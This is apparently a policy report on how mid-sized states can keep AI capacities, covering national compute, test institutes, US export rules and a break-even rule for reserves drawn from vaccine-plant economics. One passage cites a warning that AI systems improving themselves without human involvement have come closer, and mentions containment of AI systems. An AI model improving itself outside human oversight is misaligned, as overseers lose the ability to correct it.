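AI testing has similar difficulties. When a model stalls halfway through a cyber range, AISI cannot always tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Someone who has trained models is more likely to know which, and how to get the model to perform better.

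AISI is the best evidence for the opposite view. In 2023 the British government dropped the idea of building its own large model, yet its institute has become good enough at testing that leading developers give it their models before release. Some of the most useful skills also have little to do with training models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment (keeping an AI system within the limits set for it) without owning a frontier model.

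Britain had unusual advantages, though. London is home to Google DeepMind, and AISI could hire people who had worked at leading developers. Its record shows that a state can test frontier models without building them itself, but testing may be much harder in a country where nobody has built one. Chatham House suggests that states keep research expertise in selected areas, so that they can understand new AI systems and anticipate disruption without joining the race to build frontier models. A test institute could do this by adapting open-weight models, which teaches staff how training changes a model's behaviour.

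Training small models in a national laboratory will not help with everything governments want to know. AISI warned in its November letter that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". To check that claim, an evaluator has to see how developers use AI in their own research, as METR did at Anthropic. For questions like these, a state would gain more from a legal right to inspect developers, or a firm agreement with them, than from building its own model.

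## Public computing infrastructure: keeping AI compute

A test institute needs computers to run models on, and so does a ministry that wants a fallback if a foreign AI service stops. Governments use "national compute" to mean four different things, and a foreign cut-off would affect each differently.

### Four things called national compute

A state can own the chips, as with JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips at the Jülich research centre in Germany. If the United States stopped all exports, JUPITER would keep running, but it would decline over several years as its operators lost access to new chips, spare parts and eventually software updates.

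A state can also host data centres that foreign companies own, which Chatham House counts as a partial gain in sovereignty. The host can apply its own data law and, in an emergency, could seize the building. But the owner controls the software that runs the machines, and the owner's home government can give it orders. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov 2026) compares where AI suppliers have their headquarters with where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnam hosts four, and its own companies hold one. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither headquarters nor local activity alone gives a government control, as the Dutch government learned when it took charge of the chipmaker Nexperia.

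AI developers usually rent a guaranteed share of someone else's machines. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and according to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. Such contracts work until a government intervenes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026, businesses using Anthropic's newest models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. An order against a cloud company's foreign customers could cut off rented chips just as quickly.

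Finally, a country needs people who can run a large cluster, because such clusters fail often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A foreign government cannot cut off a country's access to these engineers, but better-paying companies can hire them away.

A country could rely on having AI compute through a cut-off lasting months only if the state owned the chips and employed the people running them. A foreign-owned data centre might also keep serving the country if it had a law for taking over the centre and staff who could operate it.

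### How much compute middle powers have

Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

The table lists some of the largest public AI machines in middle powers, with planned European sites and one American company's cluster for comparison.

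| Cluster | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Opened September 2025 |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | Opened September 2024 |
| Sixth national supercomputer, South Korea | About 8,500 | Ordered May 2025 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | About 6,100 | Opened January 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | About 5,400 | Opened July 2025 |
| Fir, Canada | 640 | Opened 2025 |
| EU "gigafactories", four or five sites | About 100,000 each | Planned |
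| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI, United States | About 550,000, with a path to one million | Running in 2026 |

The six public machines have about 55,000 chips in total, each roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the six machines make up about a third of one percent of it. Colossus 2 uses newer chips that are about two and a half times as fast, and has around 25 times the computing power of all six combined.

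Private sites do not close the gap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that all major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's compute in 2031.

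### How a country loses compute

A government can lose its compute by not replacing aging chips, even if it never decides to close a facility. The big cloud companies write off their servers over five to six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its machines from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly. Old chips usually still work, but newer ones do the same job with much less electricity. This will affect European operators sooner, since Woodward and Rogoyski put industrial electricity prices in Europe at roughly double those in America.

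A cluster's share of the world's computing power also shrinks as others add capacity. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep a constant share of new capacity, a state would have to buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so its budget would have to grow by about two-thirds a year, or 13-fold over five years. Keeping the same absolute amount of computing power is far cheaper, because that amount costs about a seventh as much after five years.

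Japan has renewed its public AI machine, but the machine's computing power has grown more slowly than the world's. The first version, ABCI, opened in 2018 with 4,352 chips. Its 2025 successor has about 11 times the computing power, while the world's total grew roughly 36-fold in three years at the rate Stanford HAI reports.

### What rebuilding takes

An AI computing cluster needs much less tacit knowledge than a submarine yard, where restarting work means retraining a workforce. Manufacturers sell complete computing systems, and engineers can practise on rented machines. The slow parts are getting electricity, permits and chips.

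A data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build, but an American grid connection takes three to seven years, according to Rabobank. BCG, a consultancy, reports connection queues of five to ten years in many markets. In a model by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by more than $500 million, a larger loss than doubling its electricity price would cause. Germany came last in their ranking of countries because its projects take the longest.

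Recent sites show how much build time depends on the starting point. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power. JUPITER took 23 months from contract to opening, and Britain's Isambard-AI took about 20 months from the funding announcement.

Germany has also built much faster than this. After Russia cut its gas supplies in 2022, Germany had its first liquefied natural gas terminal working within ten months, which Leicht cites as evidence that slow countries can build quickly. Parliament passed a law that shortened the approval process, and the terminal was largely a rented ship moored at a new jetty. A government could shorten approvals for a data centre in the same way. Renting the equipment at short notice would be harder. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip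 production as a binding constraint on building in 2026, and new factories take years.

Bidding for South Korea's sixth national supercomputer failed repeatedly as chip prices rose, and the government had to raise the budget by about half before it could sign a contract.

An ageing cluster's most valuable asset may therefore be its power connection. Finland's LUMI supercomputer is housed in a former paper mill in Kajaani that already had a large electricity supply. If a state lets its chips become obsolete but keeps the site, the power connection and the operators, it can rebuild its computing capacity about as fast as it can get new chips. If it loses the connection, it has to queue again for access to the grid.

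### The American rule of November 2026

A state that owns its chips must still meet American conditions. According to Morrison Foerster, for data centres that serve Chinese companies, the November export rule requires a licence above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100 chips. Sites that share work over a network count together towards this threshold.

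The rule also covers chips that left the United States earlier if their owner later starts using them this way. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A public cluster that rents out idle time therefore has to check who owns its customers.

The rule targets companies such as Moonshot, whose open-weight models many middle powers count on as a fallback. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). By early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European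 neoclouds*).

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its newest model would then be about six months old on average instead of three, in addition to however far it trailed the frontier at release. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already delayed a large model, which the sources blamed partly on American companies' defences against distillation. They said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

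This qualifies the evidence from German universities that losing people does more damage than losing buildings. Moonshot would keep its researchers and methods and still take twice as long. But shortages can also push developers to be more efficient. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches others three or four times its size.

### How much each use needs

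Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 to 5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Leicht's plan for a joint frontier developer implies nearly $100,000 per chip, partly because it assumes inexperienced builders. The table uses the whole range of these estimates.

| Use | Chips | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one large open-weight model | 16 to a few hundred | Under $1 million to about $30 million |
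| Running models for a government in a crisis | 1,000 to 3,000 | About $100 million |
| Training a model like Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 | $90 to 300 million |
| One frontier-scale training cluster | 100,000 | $3 to 10 billion |

The smallest figure is based on the memory a model needs. A current Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, fits on two standard eight-chip servers, with memory left over for processing requests. A crisis reserve of 1,000 to 3,000 chips could run roughly 60 to 190 copies, each serving many people at once. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise estimate that running models under national control would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

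Running copies of a trained model do not have to be in one place, so a government can spread them over several modest sites with ordinary power supplies. Training, however, usually happens in one building because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast links.

Public machines are already large enough for a training team to keep its skills. JUPITER has eight times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 3, and the Swiss team trained Apertus on about 4,000 of Alps's chips. But climate scientists, physicists and others share these machines. Leicht suggests handing state supercomputers to a joint AI project until its own data centres open. Doing so would push those researchers out.

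Renting suits occasional work better than steady use. The Business Times reports that renting a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down 7% in about four weeks. At that price, a year of continuous rental comes to about $63,000, roughly the cost of buying a chip and its share of a data centre. Asian data centres were then looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so other governments may be able to get better terms for a while.

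### Pooled European capacity or national sites

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain by sharing the cost. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

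The LUMI supercomputer shows that countries can share a machine. About ten countries paid for it along with the EU, and each gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. Sharing also lets countries build where they can get power soonest. Finland ranks near the top of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's list and Germany at the bottom, so a shared Finnish site might open years before a German one.

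Europe's main plan only partly uses this advantage. The OECD essay expected five gigafactories by 2027, which looks too early given how long sites wait for power. Even if all five opened, they would have 500,000 chips between them, fewer than Colossus 2 already has, and no single site would come close to its size. Spreading the sites across countries pleases more governments but leaves less money for each site, as happened with the EU's chip programme. Researchers in Bristol and France are working on ways to train one model on several countries' machines while each country keeps its own data, but links between cities are much slower than links inside a building.

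The case for national sites is strongest for running models in an emergency. In March 2020 France and Germany restricted exports of medical masks even to other EU members. A government that had to choose between its own hospitals and a neighbour's might withhold computing time in the same way. Most mid-sized states could afford a reserve for essential services, at around $100 million. A smaller state could buy a share of a neighbour's site, as long as the agreement settles which state has priority when both need it.

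## A decision model: when keeping a capacity costs less than rebuilding it

A mid-sized state can probably afford a reserve of AI chips or a test institute, but it has to pay for them every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In the 1980s economists analyzed a similar choice, whether a company should stay in a market where it is losing money.

### Why firms stay in losing businesses

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms wait until the price is well above their full costs before investing, and that they stay in business at a loss for long periods. In the textbook account, a firm enters a market when the price covers its full costs and leaves when the price no longer covers its running costs.

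Dixit explained in 1989 why a firm facing an uncertain future can benefit from waiting before it enters or leaves a market. Entering requires money the firm cannot recover, and a firm that leaves must spend it again to return. Waiting lets the firm learn more before it takes either step.

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, had already applied similar reasoning to international trade. The dollar had risen steeply between 1980 and 1985, and American firms had lost customers to foreign rivals. Most economists expected the customers to come back once the dollar fell, but many managers did not.

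In Baldwin and Krugman's model, a foreign firm pays N to enter the American market, for things like marketing and distribution, and a smaller amount, M, for each period it stays. The operating profit needed for the firm to enter is therefore N − M higher than the profit needed for it to stay. If entering costs $10 million and staying costs $2 million, the difference is $8 million. When profit falls between those two levels, the firm stays if it is already in the market but doesn't enter if it is outside. A strong dollar can bring it in, and it will stay after the dollar returns to its old level, even if the dollar never rises again. Baldwin and Krugman called their models highly simplified and did not know how large such effects were in practice.

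A country can lose an industry in the same way. A few years of cheap imports or cancelled orders may close a factory that would have survived in normal times, and it may stay closed when normal times return. A government that already has an AI test institute may also be right to keep it, even if another government facing the same costs would be right not to start one.

This reasoning is weaker for research. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project with an unpredictable outcome and found that a firm may do best to abandon it early, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Developing frontier models is more like research than running a shipyard is, so the theory gives less support for keeping a model developer than for keeping a factory.

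### A rule for governments

Governments usually keep a capacity as insurance, so they need to compare its cost with the losses it would prevent. A simple rule is to keep the capacity if

K < p × (q × D × T + S)

- K is the cost of holding the capacity for a year.
- p is the chance, each year, that the country will need it.
- D is the loss per year if the country needs the capacity and does not have it.
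- T is the number of years it would take to rebuild.
- q is the share of that loss the kept capacity would avoid.
- S is the restart cost saved, which plays the same role as N − M for the firm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that K is $0.1 billion, D is $1 billion, T is four years, q is 0.6 and S is $0.3 billion. The kept capacity is then worth $2.7 billion in an emergency. Dividing K by this gives a break-even p of 3.7% a year, or one emergency every 27 years. If p is higher, keeping the capacity is cheaper than closing it.

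The rule assumes that the emergency lasts at least as long as rebuilding would take. If it lasts only three months, T is a quarter of a year, and S is zero because nobody would start rebuilding. The break-even p rises to 67%, or one emergency every 18 months.

A government may also have reason to keep a capacity that narrowly fails the test, but only if it expects to learn more about p soon. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 6%, and the government will know which in a year. The average is 3.25%, so the rule favours closing. Keeping the capacity for that year costs $12 million more than the protection is worth, but if the government closes it, there is a 50% chance that it will want to restart, at a cost of $300 million. Dixit gives this reason for continuing to operate at a loss.

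### A test on vaccine plants

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) did a much more detailed calculation of this kind in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They used records of epidemics since 1600 and the frequency of recent ones to estimate that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year. They considered a worldwide programme to build spare vaccine capacity, costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. With the programme, the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than without it. They estimate the expected net gain at about $500 billion.

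The simple rule gives the same answer. Including 4% interest on the initial spending, the programme costs about $7.4 billion a year. If a pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year and the plants avoid half of the harm, the programme breaks even when a pandemic costs the world about $2.4 trillion a year. COVID-19 cost about $3.5 trillion a year in lost output, before counting deaths.

The result also has a wide margin for error. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were 20 times rarer, or if vaccines prevented only 3% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. They assumed that the owners could recover 70% of the yearly cost by renting the plants out between pandemics.

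### Three AI capacities

For AI, nobody has a good estimate of D, the yearly loss without the capacity. The table therefore shows how large D must be to justify keeping the capacity, assuming a 10% chance each year of needing it. That 10% and all the values of q are guesses.

| | Joint frontier developer | Test institute | Crisis computing reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (K) | $110 billion | $88 million | $30 million |
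| Years to rebuild (T) | 2–4 | 3 | 2–7 |
| Share of loss avoided (q) | 0.8 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5 |
| Restart cost saved (S) | $66 billion | $90 million | $50 million |
| Break-even loss per year (D) | $320–650 billion | $0.9–2.6 billion | $70–250 million |

The developer's figures come from Leicht's plan for the European Union, Canada and Australia. S is the part of the plan's budget that pays for things a working developer would already have, such as acquired companies and grid connections. K is a quarter of the rest, because the plan covers four years. The break-even loss is about 1.3 to 2.6% of the three economies' combined output. By Glennerster and colleagues' figures, COVID-19 cost the world about 3.6% of its output a year, so to break even, a cut-off would have to do between a third and three-quarters as much damage, relative to the size of the economy.

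The size of D decides this case, and it has to be measured against the best model the country could still use. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only months. The length of the cut-off matters too. An 18-day cut-off, like the one in June 2026, would have to cost the coalition about $1.4 trillion, roughly everything its members produce in that time.

For a national developer that trails the leaders, the result depends on q, the share of the loss that the national model avoids. Japan's reported plan costs about $1.2 billion a year. If the national model avoids half of the loss, the break-even D is about $12 billion a year. If it avoids only 5%, because free open-weight models would do nearly as well, the break-even D rises to about $117 billion a year.

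The test institute's budget is that of Britain's AI Security Institute, but its rebuilding time and restart cost are assumptions. Again, q matters most, because a test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, and few of the public evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied have the power to do so. But the 10% chance is probably too low for an institute, because ministers need to know every year what new models can do. Britain's institute costs about £1 a year per resident, so it does not have to prevent much harm to be worth the money.

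The reserve is a $100 million cluster for running models in a crisis. K, the yearly cost of keeping it, is $20 million to replace the cluster over five years plus an assumed $10 million for power and staff. S is based on South Korea, which had to raise its supercomputer budget by half when chip prices rose. T, the rebuilding time, determines how low the break-even loss is, and depends mainly on whether the state still has a site with a power connection. Even if rebuilding takes two years, the break-even loss is $250 million a year, which is small for a country that runs hospitals and tax offices on AI.

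Some states could have this reserve almost for free. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, for example, has at least eight times as many chips as a crisis reserve needs. A rule letting the government take over part of the machine in an emergency would cost little until the government used it, and researchers would then lose computing time.

### Cheaper ways to be prepared

A capacity that passes the test is better than nothing, but a cheaper arrangement may be better still. The next table uses the same invented example, in millions of dollars. The small warm capacity avoids half as much of the yearly loss as the full one. Four countries share the pooled capacity and its cost. The supplier under contract would avoid half the loss if it delivered, but it delivers only half the time. The restart plan shortens rebuilding by one year.

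| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Loss avoided if needed | Net yearly gain if p is 5% | Net yearly gain if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 100 | 2,700 | 35 | 440 |
| Small warm capacity | 30 | 1,400 | 40 | 250 |
| Pooled, only one country needs it | 25 | 2,700 | 110 | 515 |
| Pooled, all four need it at once | 25 | 675 | 9 | 110 |
| Supply contract | 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |
| Restart plan | 5 | 1,200 | 55 | 235 |

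With these figures, a full capacity is worth keeping once p exceeds 3.7%, but the restart plan is better value until p reaches about 6%. Pooling looks like the best option unless the members need the capacity at the same time.

**Warm capacity.** A reserve that stands idle may not work when the country needs it. Glennerster and colleagues cite Emergent BioSolutions, an American company that held reserve contracts but had contamination problems when it had to make Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They recommend encouraging reserve plants to make other vaccines until they are needed. In AI, a small training team could spend ordinary years adapting open-weight models for ministries.

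The EU has pooled vaccine capacity through EU FAB. *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023), from the EU's health and digital agency, HaDEA, describes contracts with manufacturers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain for 325 million doses a year. The companies keep their plants up to date and their staff trained, and start production if the European Commission decides to buy. The price is unclear because HaDEA (2022) called €160 million the yearly budget, while the Commission's factsheet *EU FAB* (2022) called it the overall budget. Even at €160 million a year, the scheme would cost only about 50 cents a year for each dose of reserved output. In 2026 the Commission planned to pilot the same approach for protective equipment.

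Glennerster and colleagues see pooling as insurance, because a pandemic hits countries at different times and with different force. An American cut-off of AI models might hit everyone at once. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the June order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy. Partners would then compete for shared chips, but not for a shared model, because every member can copy the file. Pooling is therefore safer for developing a fallback model than for providing the computers to run it.

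Pooling also invites free-riding. A country that prepares leaves more supplies for others in a crisis, so each government is tempted to let its neighbours pay. Glennerster and colleagues suggest that a country is more likely to join if it believes the agreement would collapse without it.

**Supply contracts.** The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) found that none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements gave it priority access to vaccines, unlike the British and American ones. Later contracts added penalties for late delivery, which give suppliers a reason to deliver on time but do not help against a government order such as the June directive.

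Glennerster and colleagues prefer paying for vaccine production capacity to paying for doses. A company that has sold a fixed number of doses gains little by delivering them early, and each sale pushes other buyers down the queue. Reserving capacity speeds up delivery to everyone in the queue. The equivalent in AI is to pay for a data centre that the buyer controls rather than for a promise of service.

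A restart plan is the cheapest option, but it leaves the country without the capacity for most of the rebuilding time. RAND's advice on smart shutdown lists what a factory should preserve, and a laboratory could likewise keep its code, its data and its records of failed training runs. Birkler and colleagues also considered producing more than the country needs and storing the surplus. Any government can store open-weight models, although they become outdated. Plans also need to be practised, but the European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that the Commission did not intend to test its pandemic purchasing system with simulations.

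### Where the numbers can mislead

The weakest input is p. Glennerster and colleagues could draw on centuries of epidemics, while AI has had one cut-off. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is one event in four years, which is statistically compatible with any rate from one cut-off in 160 years to more than one a year. Nobody has observed a cut-off that lasted for years, the kind that would justify having a frontier developer.

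The end of the order did not reduce p to zero. Bove called the settlement between Anthropic and the government a fragile truce. Days later Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that Washington still decided which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Instead of guessing p, a government can calculate the break-even value and judge whether the true value is clearly above or below it. That judgment is fairly easy for the computing reserve, but reasonable people will disagree about a joint developer.

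T and S can also rise when many countries need help at once, as Canada found when it sought vaccine experts in 2020. If a general cut-off lengthened rebuilding from four years to six in the invented example, and doubled the restart cost saved, the break-even p would fall from 3.7% to 2.4%. Estimates based on calm years therefore undervalue an existing capacity.

Obsolescence weakens the case for keeping a capacity. If an outdated capacity avoids only 10% of the loss instead of 60%, the break-even p rises from 3.7% to 14%. The cost of keeping a capacity current can also rise each year. If K doubled every year and nothing else changed, the break-even p would pass 100% within five years, and no level of danger would justify the expense. The cost of training leading models has been growing at least that fast. The loss from a cut-off may also be growing as countries rely more on AI, so a government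 should redo the calculation every year or two.

The rule also treats each capacity separately. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, instead model a government dividing a budget among data, computing, models and local norms. In their model, control over models depends partly on data multiplied by computing, so money for one achieves less if the other is missing. They advise dividing the budget so that the last dollar spent in each area does equal good. Their model leaves out emergencies and lets the government choose the weights, so it cannot show whether a reserve is worth its cost. But capacities do depend on each other, since a test institute with no computers to run models on has a low q, as does a computing cluster without engineers.

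The people who know K, T and S best usually work for the organisation under review, so they have reason to describe rebuilding as slow and the danger as large. Moderna, for example, commissioned the most favourable estimate of its Melbourne plant's value. Companies bidding for restart work, by contrast, have reason to understate its cost. Auditors can check these inputs, and a funding law with an end date forces someone to review them again.

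A government can measure q directly by switching off the foreign model in one tax office or hospital for a day, running the fallback, and recording how much of the normal work gets done.
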